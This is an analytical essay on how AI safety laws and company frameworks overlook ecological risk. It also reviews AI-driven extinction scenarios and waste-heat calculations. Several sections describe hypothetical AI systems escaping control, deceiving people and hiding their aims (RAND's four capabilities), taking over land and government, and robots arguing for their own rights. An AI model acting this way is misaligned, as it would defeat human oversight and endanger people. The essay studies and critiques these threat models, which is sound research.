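In its findings, California's legislature names "artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control" as its concerns. It mentions nature there only as something AI could help with, through wildfire prevention and climate science. A New York State Senate bill (2026) has nearly the same passage, with climate modelling in place of climate science.

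The definition of "catastrophic risk" will not be easy to change in California. Each year a state agency must recommend updates to the three definitions that determine which models and companies the law covers, but "catastrophic risk" is not among them. New York's supervisory office can recommend any change to that state's law in its annual report, due from 2028. Illinois copied the definition almost word for word, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The definition is harder to revise now that three state laws match.

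These particular laws give an AI developer no reason to think about aquifers or forests, though other American laws cover them.

### Company frameworks

The laws resemble the companies' own policies partly because they grew out of them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from a research centre on AI governance, describes the company frameworks as a foundation for the rules in California, New York and the EU. The people involved also overlap. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who led one of the working groups behind the European code, chairs the International AI Safety Report. So a dozen documents that all concentrate on biological weapons and cyberattacks should not count as independent judgements that these are the risks that matter.

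The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined catastrophic risk as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths, that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without the model. Both conditions exclude most ecological damage. An AI irrigation planner, for example, acts through farmers' decisions, and some of those farmers might have expanded anyway.

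Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026. The company calls it "our voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks", and its main categories are chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and AI that automates research. By July, the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is built around published risk reports with external review. These reports are more flexible than a fixed list of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic could add a chapter on ecological risks to one without redesigning the policy.

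The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework had three categories with full testing: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI also explained how it chose them, which few companies do. A risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" (it did not exist to the same degree before advanced AI), and either instantaneous or irremediable.

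Damage to the biosphere meets some of these conditions. The loss of a species or a continent's topsoil would be severe and irremediable, and irremediable harm qualifies even when it is slow. The "net new" and "measurable" conditions are harder to meet. People were draining aquifers long before AI existed, and no laboratory test of a model would predict how much faster they will drain them with it.

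The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and misalignment. Microsoft's framework of February 2025 covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy. Amazon's, from the same month, covered CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. None of these frameworks had an environmental category.

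All five companies have signed the European code, so each has also promised to consider the environment when it looks for systemic risks in Europe. They may have done so, but none has added an environmental category to the policies it applies worldwide.

AI companies also publish principles for how their models should behave. Anthropic wrote in its January 2026 constitution for Claude that it wants the model to respect what it cannot replace, including in the natural world, but this is one of many considerations for the model to weigh. The constitution's absolute prohibitions cover matters such as mass-casualty weapons, attacks on critical infrastructure and attempts to disempower humanity. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, has similar red lines on weapons, terrorism, child abuse and mass surveillance.

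A general instruction to respect nature might stop one destructive project, but not the combined effect of a thousand ordinary irrigation requests. The refusal rules that Rogers proposes have the same limit.

### Official reports and ethics guidelines

The International AI Safety Report is this field's closest equivalent to the reports of the UN's climate panel. Its first full edition, in January 2025, covered the environment more fully than the later one. It classed environmental risks as systemic risks, alongside unemployment and market concentration, and its section on them was mostly about the electricity, water and raw materials that AI consumes. The section had much less on how AI might change farming, mining or fishing, although those changes are the larger part of the subject.

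The 2026 edition has no section on environmental risks. The systemic risks it covers are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The panel left out the environmental effects of data centres because it had decided to concentrate on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, not because it found that the problem had gone away. Still, governments that use the report as their guide to AI risk will read less about the environment than they did a year earlier.

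Ethics guidelines from companies, governments, professional associations and charities are a broader and older body of documents. Pérez-Ortiz estimates that 16 to 26 per cent of them address the natural world. The low end matches a 2019 review in which Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena found sustainability in 14 of 84 guidelines and transparency in 73.

These counts partly support the complaint of neglect. The 2019 review came before ChatGPT, and many of the guidelines were about software that sorts job applications or approves loans, where ecosystems are not an obvious concern. A count of mentions also doesn't show whether they lead to any requirements. The European code, for example, mentions ecosystems but requires no ecological test.

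The table puts the documents side by side.

| Document and version | Risks that companies must or do assess | Environmental damage |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice, July 2025 | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation | Mentioned |
| California SB 53, in force | CBRN weapons, escape from control, unsupervised cyberattacks and certain crimes | Absent |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | Absent |
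| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Nearly the same as California | Absent |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage, automated research | Absent |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Absent |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | CBRN, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment | Absent |
| Microsoft, February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, advanced autonomy | Absent |
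| Amazon, February 2025 | CBRN, cyber, automated AI research | Absent |
| International AI Safety Report, 2025 | No duties on companies | Mentioned |
| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | No duties on companies | Absent |

These documents largely support the premise that threat models built on bioweapons and cyberattacks miss AI risks to the biosphere. The main exception is the European search for further risks, which could in principle identify harm that involves no attacker and no malfunction.

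### The case for concentrating on biological and cyber risks

The focus on weapons and hacking in these documents may be justified. Testing takes skilled staff and time, and there are four good reasons to spend both on these threats.

Companies can measure dangerous capabilities by giving a model virology problems, comparing its answers with those of experts, and repeating the test on the next model. Bioweapons and cyberattacks also involve people who can be stopped, by closing an account or calling the police. A pathogen can spread widely before anyone knows it exists, so the safeguards have to be in place beforehand. Most countries already have environmental laws and agencies that license wells, restrict logging and fine polluters, whereas five years ago no agency had the job of checking whether a chatbot could help make a weapon.

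The aquifer case is a fair test of these reasons. Suppose the thousand farms are in California's Central Valley.

Bioweapon and cyberattack risks are easier to measure than harm to the biosphere, which favours the narrow focus on them. Any test of the irrigation planner before release would find that it saves 10 per cent of the water per hectare, and the testers would record that as a benefit. The harm comes from the rebound effect, whose size depends on crop prices and on what neighbouring farms do. An AI company could monitor how people use the planner once it is on sale, as the European code already requires for systemic risks. But this monitoring is closer to economics than to model testing, and few AI safety teams have anyone who can do it.

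The point about actors holds too, since closing one farm's account would leave 999 others pumping.

Defenders also get a long warning, because the wells take about ten years to run dry. But the warning helps only if someone has the authority to act on it and does. Farmers in the Central Valley, for example, have known for decades that they were pumping too much groundwater.

That leaves environmental law as the main safeguard. California's Sustainable Groundwater Management Act of 2014 requires local agencies to balance pumping with supply, by 2040 in the most overdrawn areas. Agencies can cap how much each user takes, and the state can step in if their plans are inadequate. These powers are far better suited to the problem than any tests an AI company could run on its models.

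If the farms all adopted the planner at the end of 2026, their wells would run dry around 2037, three years before the deadline. Local agencies have to meet interim targets every five years, so they would probably notice, but their plans don't account for a sudden fall in the cost of growing crops. The company selling the planner would be the first able to foresee the problem, because it would know how many farms had signed up and where, but no AI law requires it to tell the water agency.

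The defence is therefore a strong argument against adding an ecology test to pre-release model testing, but a weaker one against asking AI companies for anything. Requiring them to share regional figures on use would cost little and would make existing environmental law work better. The defence is also weaker outside places like California. The Aral Sea's rivers, for example, cross several countries, and nobody there has the power to impose a cap on all of them.

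## Scenarios in which AI destroys the conditions for human life

Environmental limits, such as a cap on pumping from an aquifer, work only while people have the power to impose them. The best-known scenarios in which AI makes the Earth unliveable are largely about how people could lose that power, and the ecological damage comes near the end of these scenarios.

A written scenario helps to identify what would have to happen before AI could destroy the conditions for human life. Sienicki and Sienicki treat every transition in such a scenario as a separate claim. Evidence that AI could cause severe disruption, for instance, is not evidence that people would fail to recover from it. They don't estimate the probability of extinction, and a scenario can't provide that estimate. If a scenario has seven steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the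 whole scenario has a chance of only about 21 per cent. Many different scenarios could share an ending, though, so one implausible detail does little to show that the ending is unlikely.

### Critch and Tsimerman's farmland story

Critch and Tsimerman first sort the ways AI could kill nearly everyone by whether anyone intended the killing. They call the unintended cases "unintentional omnicide" and divide the intended ones by who intended them: a state, an institution such as a company, a small group of individuals, or an AI system. The categories are defined to cover every case, including the unintentional ones, which popular accounts such as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) tend to leave out.

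The farmland story is their example of unintentional omnicide. It opens in 2026 with language models handling business correspondence. Humanoid robots become common from 2027, first as assistants and then as friends. By 2028 or 2029 people are debating whether robots deserve moral rights, and many robots have been trained or told to argue that they do. Some countries grant them rights. Politicians come close to promising that they will follow their AI advisers, the economy improves on paper, and a few countries let AI systems run for office.

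In 2030 unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons. They promise to give their earnings to charity, apart from small dividends for their makers, and soon do almost all paid work. They also become the main consumers, so share prices no longer reflect how well people live. Solar panels start to replace crops only once people have little money and a minority of the votes.

| Step | Kind | What could stop it |
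|---|---|---|
| Robots do almost all work better or more cheaply than people | Technical | Robots stay unreliable or expensive |
| Robots earn, own and spend money | Political | The law keeps ownership with people |
| Most people lose their income | Economic and political | Taxes on machine output pay everyone an income |
| AI systems hold office and human voters become a minority | Political | Constitutions reserve both roles for people |
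| Machine infrastructure outbids farms for land | Economic | Food prices rise, or zoning protects farmland |
| Pollution that harms only people increases | Technical and political | Governments enforce pollution limits |
| People fail to reverse any of this | Political and military | People still control the police, army or power supply |

The scenario depends mostly on its political steps. If robots did all the work but people owned them, the income would go to people, who would spend part of it on food. If too few people owned robots, that would be a problem of inequality, which governments already have ways of dealing with.

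Whether land keeps growing food depends heavily on people's incomes. Suppose a hectare of grain feeds fifteen people for a year and a solar company offers $3,000 a year for the land (the numbers are invented). To keep the hectare in crops, each of the fifteen has to pay $200 for the land, plus the cost of growing the grain. Anyone with an ordinary wage in a rich country could afford that. As farms close, food becomes scarcer and people bid more for it, so the market protects farming as long as people have money. But if machine companies will pay $60,000, each person's share rises to $4,000, and someone with an income of $3,000 starves. Markets have let people starve this way before. Ireland exported food during the famine of the 1840s because the people who needed it couldn't pay, and about a million people died.

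A tax on machine output, shared out equally, could keep farms open even without a law about farmland, because people would have money to buy food. The pollution step is harder to fix with money, because a person can't buy clean air for a whole region.

The "unintentional" label is just about defensible, because most people in the story die of hunger rather than in the fighting. But near the end, people rise up and machines kill them off "as pests", which is clearly intentional and removes the last chance to reopen the farms. Under Critch and Tsimerman's own rule, an intent to kill some people makes the whole event intentional if nearly everyone dies as a result. A scenario with no violence would need an explanation for why people starved without rising up.

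Critch and Tsimerman's example of intentional killing by AI also ends with the biosphere destroyed. In it, AI systems that no longer need human workers harvest living things, including people, as fuel and building material for carbon-based machines. The ecological outcome is much the same, but preventing it would mean keeping control of particular AI systems rather than of the land market.

### Why machines could thrive where people die

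All these scenarios assume that an environment can suit machines and kill people. Andrew Critch and David Krueger explain why this is possible in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). People need oxygen, liquid water, complex food, and temperature, pressure and radiation within narrow limits, while machines already operate on the sea floor, in space and on Mars. Critch and Krueger therefore argue that most possible future states of the Earth would be unsurvivable. If an AI transformed the whole planet in ways people could not stop, and nobody had tried to make that AI safe, the result would probably be one of those states. Each route to disaster is unlikely, but there are many, because losing any one necessity is enough to kill people.

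Machines can tolerate a wider range of conditions than humans can. The conclusion that Earth would probably become uninhabitable for humans is weaker, because Critch and Krueger compare the future Earth to an arbitrary planet. Companies and governments would be making choices while people lived here, and Critch and Krueger accept that enough care could change the odds. Machines also depend on their surroundings more than the argument suggests. Chip factories need very clean water, heat makes computers harder to cool, and steel rusts.

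### What could drive the change

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a single AI system could cause such destruction through "infrastructure profusion", turning much of the world into equipment for an apparently harmless goal. Even an AI told to make exactly one million paper clips might never stop, because it could always build more instruments to check its count. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence could kill people as a side effect of building power plants and factories, which could give off enough heat to make the planet unliveable. Whether they would produce that much heat is a question for physical calculation. Both are loss-of-control scenarios that end in ecological destruction. They don't depend on a land market or robot voters, but they require one or a few AI systems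 that nobody can stop.

Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) attributes the catastrophe to competition rather than a single system. In its main story, the "production web", companies adopt software that manages staff and recommends more profitable decisions, and those that hold back fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction and utilities trade more and more with one another until they can operate without people. They keep selling people cheap goods, which makes it very hard to prove in court that they do harm. By the time people understand the danger, they depend on these companies for basic needs. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then dwindle until nobody can survive.

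Oxygen depletion is the least plausible threat on that list. The air holds so much oxygen that burning all known fossil fuel reserves would use up less than 1 per cent of it. Farmland and fresh water would run out long before oxygen did.

Critch told the production web story in three versions, all of which end in extinction. Managers lose their jobs first in one version and engineers in another, and in the third the banks automate instead of being bypassed. Critch argues that competitive pressure produces the same outcome whoever takes each step, much as a group walking to a restaurant gets there even if one member wanders off for a while. If so, fixing one company's AI would achieve little. This is a good reason to take the family of stories more seriously than any single one, but it also makes the idea hard to test, because a wrong prediction about who automates first never counts against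 it.

Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen propose a slower process that they call "substrate-needs convergence". Suppose machines can maintain and reproduce themselves without human help. They will vary as they learn and as their parts change, and variants that happen to make their surroundings more suitable for machines will tend to last and spread. Over a long period, conditions on Earth drift towards what hardware needs and away from what people need, even if no machine has that goal.

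Landry and Ellen also argue that no control system could correct all of this drift, a claim that is much harder to accept. Engineers can copy software almost perfectly, so selection has less variation to act on than it does in living things. A control system also wouldn't need to follow every effect of every machine if it could keep air, water and soil within safe limits. Landry and Ellen can reply that the control system would itself be a machine that changes over time. That is a fair worry about a system that has to work for thousands of years, but it is far from proof that control is impossible.

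Fewer people reached this idea independently than the number of works suggests. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) made a related complaint, that most technical papers on extinction risk had concentrated on a single misaligned AI system. Critch wrote or co-wrote this complaint, the fragility argument, the production web and the farmland story, so they are best read as one researcher's view, developed with different colleagues over five years.

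### How people could lose the power to object

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), which Krueger also co-wrote, Jan Kulveit and colleagues provide much of the missing political explanation. They argue that economies, governments and cultures have served people fairly well partly because they needed them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the incentive to serve people weakens. Losses of human influence also reinforce one another, because a company that no longer needs staff can lobby a government that no longer needs their taxes.

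Oil states already have a mild version of this problem, since a government that lives on oil revenue has less reason to please its taxpayers. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. That suggests institutions can survive if people build them before the money arrives, although Norway still needs its citizens to do most of its work.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people might lose influence without wanting to, but Critch, in *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), expects some to give it up willingly. Critch calls this attitude "successionism", the acceptance that machines will replace humanity within our lifetimes. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, Critch thinks that more than 1 per cent of AI developers hold it, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent. This estimate is a personal impression, and AI developers are an unusual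 group, but even a small group could matter a great deal if it owned the machines.

Unlike the stories, the essay also gives probabilities. Critch estimates a chance of about 35 per cent that humanity goes extinct by losing control of one of the first human-level AI systems. He gives a further 50 per cent to extinction through "industrial dehumanization", in which an economy that no longer needs people kills them through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some combination. That leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival. By these figures, if humanity survived the arrival of such systems, its chance of dying out afterwards would still be 50/65, or about 77 per cent. Critch bases the estimates on years of study and practice in forecasting but gives no calculation that anyone could check, so they are little more than an informed opinion.

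Critch proposes protecting industries that serve only people, such as healthcare, farming and education, so that powerful businesses have a stake in keeping people alive. Critch runs a health company and so has an interest in this advice, as the essay makes clear. The proposal fits the farmland scenario, because a rich farming industry would lobby hard against covering its fields with solar panels. But farms need money to lobby, and they will have it only as long as their customers have money to spend.

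O'Neill and colleagues blame the economy's goal of endless growth, and think a superintelligent AI trained on that goal could come to treat people as one more resource. They propose replacing maximising with "satisficing", which means meeting several basic needs at once while staying under several ecological ceilings. They also want governments to cap energy and material use. A cap that included land would stop the farmland story at its fifth step, however much the solar panels earned. Governments would have to adopt it before then, because by that step people are already a minority of voters.

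Their diagnosis is less well supported than their remedy. Companies train AI models on text and tasks, and an economy that aims for growth doesn't necessarily produce models that pursue it. Rivalry also drives the production web, and a country that had given up on growth would still face it if a neighbour was building an army of drones. It is also unclear how much ecological damage AI-driven growth would do. According to O'Neill and colleagues, macroeconomic models of AI focus on jobs and leave out the environment.

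### RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone

A 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy, started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove this by working out whether an AI that set out to kill everyone could succeed with nuclear war, pathogens or climate change. They did not ask whether an AI would try, and they did not count a collapse that left survivors as extinction.

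Michael Vermeer, who led the study, described the results in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025). Nuclear war would probably leave survivors even if an AI launched every warhead in the world. Pathogens were a plausible threat, but killing everyone with them would be very difficult because some communities would isolate themselves. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could revive the species.

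Ordinary global warming would not make the whole Earth uninhabitable, since people could move towards the poles. Deliberate climate alteration could, because industry can make greenhouse gases far more powerful than carbon dioxide, and enough of them could leave people nowhere to live. An AI would have to organise this on a large scale without international monitors noticing.

The team concluded that an AI would need four capabilities, and would fail if it lacked any of them:

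- It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
- It would have to gain control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants.
- It would have to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing.
- It would have to keep going after society collapsed and nobody was left to support it.

Vermeer adds that none of the team's extinction scenarios could happen by accident. The RAND team only looked at an AI trying to kill everyone through one of three familiar threats, so this does not necessarily contradict Critch and Tsimerman. The farmland story requires only two of the four capabilities. The robots do not aim to cause extinction, and they do not need to hide anything because every purchase of land is legal. They do need control of physical systems, which they buy, and an economy that can run without people.

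RAND's point about survivors is a more serious problem for the farmland scenario. The end of commercial farming would kill billions, but some people would probably survive by fishing, herding and growing potatoes in places too steep or dark for solar panels. To kill them as well, the machine economy would have to occupy or poison almost every habitable place. Even if it didn't, the survivors could never recover if machines held the good land for ever.

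The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning organisation, replied to RAND in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It objected that an advanced AI need not limit itself to the three methods RAND considered, and that it could take control long before it was able to kill everyone, then cause extinction by any means and at any speed. Its example is the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly 0.01 per cent of the Dutch population.

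The reply is right that conquest takes far less killing than extinction. But the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and could occupy it. An AI would need some equivalent, so RAND's requirement that it control physical systems still applies. It would have more time, though, because a ruler with no opposition could let the farms disappear over a century.

### Would it really happen this way?

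One of the best objections to the slow version came from readers of Critch's essay on the discussion forum LessWrong, who argued that technology able to replace the entire human economy could also kill everyone quickly, through an attack or an accident, so industrial dehumanization would never finish. Critch largely agreed about extinctions completed within ten years, but he expects the slow process to last until the 2040s.

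A hostile AI that wanted people dead would have faster methods than buying up farmland to starve them, and this objection is decisive against stories in which it does so. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, the robots aren't trying to kill everyone, so they have no reason to choose a faster method. The objection still makes the story's ending less likely, because anyone with access to such machines could misuse them during the many years before the farms closed. That would shift the risk back towards the usual threat models, such as bioweapons and cyberattacks, without making the world safer.

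The second objection was that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's political and economic power. On this view, the harder part would be getting them to agree that extinction was coming and what to do about it, and AI might help with both. Governments are especially unlikely to abandon farming quietly. Many subsidise it, restrict building on farmland and store grain in case of shortages, and hunger can lead to unrest.

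The farmland scenario would kill people worldwide only if these protections failed almost everywhere. In one version of the production web, countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind. But a country that falls behind can still feed itself if it keeps its farms. Its main problem would be keeping out richer neighbours run by machines, which is a military question. The scenario is weakest here, and Critch and Tsimerman deal with resistance in one sentence.

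Owners might also protect the biosphere, since an AI that really serves a company's shareholders has a reason not to ruin their food and water. But each company causes only a small part of the damage, so restraint by one would do little, as with the thousand farmers over one aquifer. Wealthy shareholders can also buy imported food and water filters, or move away.

A capable AI might also have its own reasons to keep the biosphere alive. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that maps arguments about AI risk, finds five speakers who expect superintelligent AI to help solve existential threats such as climate change and engineered disease. It also records the view that AI and biological life can coexist. An AI might preserve living things because they contain information that no laboratory could recreate, and machines that could use the rest of the solar system would give up very little by sparing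 the Earth. Yudkowsky replies to the last point that an AI wouldn't necessarily spare the Earth just because it could easily do so.

Even an AI that valued nature might not preserve enough of it to feed humanity. A few large reserves would satisfy scientific curiosity, but eight billion people need most of the world's good farmland. In a competitive economy, almost every AI system would also have to leave that farmland for food, because one company could buy whatever land another spared. Some rule would have to bind all of them, and it would matter little to the people who depend on the food whether humans or machines wrote it.

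## Calculations of how much industrial growth and heat the Earth can absorb

Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a superintelligence's factories could overheat the planet is easier to check than most claims about AI, because it depends on a few measured quantities. The same quantities can be used to calculate how much ordinary industrial growth the Earth could absorb.

### How energy use heats the planet

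Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A car warms its brakes, its tyres and the air it pushes aside, and a computer chip turns practically all its electricity into heat at once. Dividing the power by the Earth's surface area gives the average heating:

heating (W/m²) = power (W) ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²

The planet then warms until it radiates the extra heat into space. Each extra watt per square metre eventually causes roughly 0.8 °C of warming. That estimate comes from climate research on carbon dioxide. Doubling the amount in the air traps nearly 4 W/m² and leads to about 3 °C of warming. The 0.8 °C estimate could be a quarter too high or too low.

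Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, put world energy use at 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). Spread over the Earth's surface, that is 0.04 W/m², enough for about 0.03 °C of warming. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency. That averages 55 gigawatts, or 0.0001 W/m², and warms the planet by less than a ten-thousandth of a degree, although a data centre may warm its own neighbourhood. The agency projected in November 2026 that data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, which would still be only 0.0002 W/m².

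Greenhouse gases trap 2.7 W/m² of heat, according to an estimate cited in *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024). That is nearly 70 times the heat from all human energy use and about 25,000 times the heat from data centres.

Even data centres warm the Earth more through their carbon emissions than through their direct heat. Data centres cause less than 1 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Epoch AI, a research group. Carbon dioxide in the air rises by about 2.5 parts per million a year, which adds roughly 0.03 W/m². If data centres cause half a per cent of that rise, one year of their emissions traps about 0.00015 W/m², slightly more than all their direct heat. Much of that carbon dioxide goes on trapping heat for centuries, while the direct heat stops when the servers are switched off.

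The planetary boundaries framework sets its limit for extra trapped heat at 1 W/m². Waste heat alone would reach that level at 510 TW, about 26 times today's energy use.

| Growth in total energy use | Time to reach 510 TW |
|---|---|
| 2.1% a year, the average since 1964 | About 150 years |
| 3% a year | About 110 years |
| 15% a year, the recent rate for data centres | About 23 years |
| 30% a year | About 12 years |
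| Doubling every year | Under 5 years |

The rates of 2.1 and 15 per cent come from Nachtrieb and Smith. The world economy has grown by about 3 per cent a year since 1900, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, which uses "explosive growth" to mean growth of 30 per cent a year.

The International Energy Agency's projection implies that data centres' power use will grow by about 15 per cent a year. At that rate, starting from 55 gigawatts, data centres alone would need about 65 years to reach 510 TW. They would need 11 years if their total power use grew as fast as the record capacity of a single data centre, which has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*.

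### Why solar power adds less heat

Coal and nuclear plants release energy that would otherwise stay in the fuel. They typically turn about a third of their heat into electricity, so each unit of electricity adds about three units of heat to the environment, two at the plant and one where somebody uses the power. Fusion plants would probably be similar, since most designs also use heat to drive turbines.

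Sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway, so a solar panel adds heat only if it is darker than the surface it covers. Suppose, using invented but realistic numbers, that sunlight averages 200 W/m² over day and night, and a panel reflects 10 per cent of it and turns 20 per cent into electricity. The panel absorbs 180 W/m², all of which eventually becomes heat, including the 40 W/m² it delivers as electricity. Grassland that reflects 20 per cent of the light would have absorbed 160 W/m², so the panel adds 20 W/m². Pale desert that reflects 35 per cent would have absorbed 130 W/m², so the panel adds 50 W/m² there.

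| Source | Heat added per unit of electricity | Electricity supply that adds 1 W/m² | Area of panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, fission or fusion | 3 | 170 TW | None |
| Solar on pale desert | 1.25 | 410 TW | 10 million km² |
| Solar on grassland | 0.5 | 1,020 TW | 26 million km² |

The coal figure leaves out carbon dioxide. For comparison, the Sahara covers about 9 million square kilometres and the world's cropland about 16 million. A solar-powered economy would therefore need an enormous amount of land before its heat became a serious problem.

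Balbi and Lingam's formulas include this change in reflection. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) leaves it out and calls solar and wind power "thermodynamically safe" because they only redirect heat that is already in the system. That is a fair approximation for solar panels on dark ground, but not for panels on bright sand.

### Waste heat over the centuries

Balbi and Lingam, who are astrobiologists and do not discuss AI, ask how long any technological species could increase its energy use before it ruined its own planet. They assume that growth is steady and that all the energy becomes heat. Their two danger points are 6 °C of warming, which some ecological models link to a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and a temperature of about 42 °C, at which an Earth-like planet could begin to lose its water. They find that, at 1 per cent growth a year, such a planet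 would become uninhabitable within about 1,000 years of the start of growth.

Their formula gives only about 0.3 °C of warming per W/m² because it leaves out feedbacks such as the extra water vapour in warmer air. By that formula, 6 °C of warming would take about 520 times today's energy use, while the usual figure of 0.8 °C lowers this to about 190 times. The difference hardly affects the timing. At 3 per cent annual growth, the Earth would warm by 6 °C in about 210 years by their formula and 180 years by the usual figure.

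Greater efficiency wouldn't delay the danger for long either. Cutting waste heat tenfold would delay it by about 78 years at 3 per cent annual growth, and by little more than three years if energy use doubled annually. As long as growth is exponential, the date it reaches the limit depends far more on its rate than on the exact limit.

Nachtrieb and Smith extend the same reasoning to calculate that, at 15 per cent growth a year, waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in 67 years. They apply the growth rate of data centres to all the energy people use. If only data centres grew that fast, reaching boiling point would take about 40 years longer. They also leave out climate change and pollution, and accept that higher electricity prices could slow AI's growth well before then. They call solar collection in space "the obvious next step" if growth continues, and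 Smith works for Blue Origin, a rocket company.

### The 6.5-year countdown

Zhu and Zhu's first paper, from March 2026, treats AI as both a source of heat and a way to reduce it. Their basic equation starts with humanity's present heat output, subtracts the waste that AI eliminates and adds the heat that AI produces. They estimate, without giving a source, that planning the best routes for the world's large cargo ships would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours of computing and save tens of thousands of tonnes of fuel. A tonne of ship fuel holds about 11,000 kilowatt-hours, so on these figures the fuel saved would hold roughly 10,000 times the energy used for computing.

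Zhu and Zhu expect a rebound effect. Their four futures depend on whether AI saves energy and what happens to the savings: AI never delivers them, society keeps them, society spends them on more computing, or AI expands until it reaches the limit of what the Earth can absorb. They do not quantify that limit, so readers cannot tell how close it is. They also write that the Earth's "heat outlet" is working near its maximum capacity, but it has no fixed maximum, because a warmer planet radiates more heat. The danger is how hot the planet has to get before it radiates as much heat as it gains.

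The sequel, from April 2026, has a number. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, propose AI and its heat as a tenth planetary boundary, and warn that accumulating heat will cross critical ecological thresholds in less than 6.5 years. The calculation has three steps:

1. The world is 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, which they treat as the threshold.
2. Each degree of warming takes 4.76 × 10²³ joules, mostly to heat the oceans, so 0.3 °C takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules.
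3. The Earth currently absorbs 1.36 W/m² more than it loses, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Dividing one by the other gives 6.5 years.

This calculation doesn't include AI's heat. Data centres used 1.7 × 10¹⁸ joules of electricity in 2025, less than a ten-thousandth of the heat the Earth gains in a year. Switching off every data centre would therefore extend the 6.5 years by less than five hours.

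Zhu and Zhu call AI's heat "currently a minor factor" but suggest that unrestrained AI could cut the countdown to four or five years. For waste heat to do that, AI would have to use an average of 200 to 430 TW over the whole period, from the first year on. That is at least ten times humanity's total energy use.

The 6.5 years is only an estimate of how soon greenhouse warming will reach 1.5 °C, and an uncertain one. If only 0.1 °C of warming remains before that limit, the estimate falls to about two years. But the recent warming rate of roughly 0.3 °C a decade suggests about ten years from Zhu and Zhu's own starting point. They also assume that the global ecosystem collapses irreversibly at 1.5 °C. Governments chose that target because risks rise as warming continues, not because it is a known point of general collapse.

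A separate boundary for AI's heat also seems unnecessary. The climate boundary already limits the extra heat that people cause, so researchers could add waste heat to that total if it became large enough to matter.

### How fast an automated economy could grow

Waste heat could become important within decades only if energy use grew far faster than it ever has. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that such growth is possible once AI can do all human cognitive work, which would also let it operate robots. Binder works at Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

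The argument uses input-output tables, in which governments record what each industry buys from the others. Binder takes the American tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, replaces the workers with robots and computer chips, and calculates how fast the economy could grow if it reinvested everything it made. Physical output would double about once a year, even with no new technology. If half the output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

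Growth could be this fast because a robot quickly pays for itself. A $30,000 robot that replaces labour costing $30 an hour does so in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of continuous work. Building many more factories today would make little sense because nobody would be free to staff them, but an automated economy could build its own workforce.

Growth would be slower at first. Binder expects electricity generation to take about four years to double and another two to double again. If total world energy use followed that path and each later doubling took one to two years, it would reach 510 TW roughly nine to eleven years after the boom began.

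Growth on this scale depends on full automation, and Binder wrote in August 2026 that AI systems were not close to it. *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 1*, Binder's more detailed account of the calculation, accepts that economists who forecast slow growth may be right that full automation won't happen. One reader doubted that chip production could expand fast enough. Another asked who would buy all the output, since nobody needs a new car every other day. A third replied that the owners could spend without limit on an arms race. That answer is disturbing but good, because the growth doesn't need consumers if rival states or companies want the machines.

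Binder also finds that building an economy four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it at that scale would be catastrophic for the climate. Metals are less of a constraint, because mining is only about 1 per cent of output and could become far more expensive without slowing growth much. Switching from fossil fuels to solar or nuclear power would bring the doubling time closer to two years.

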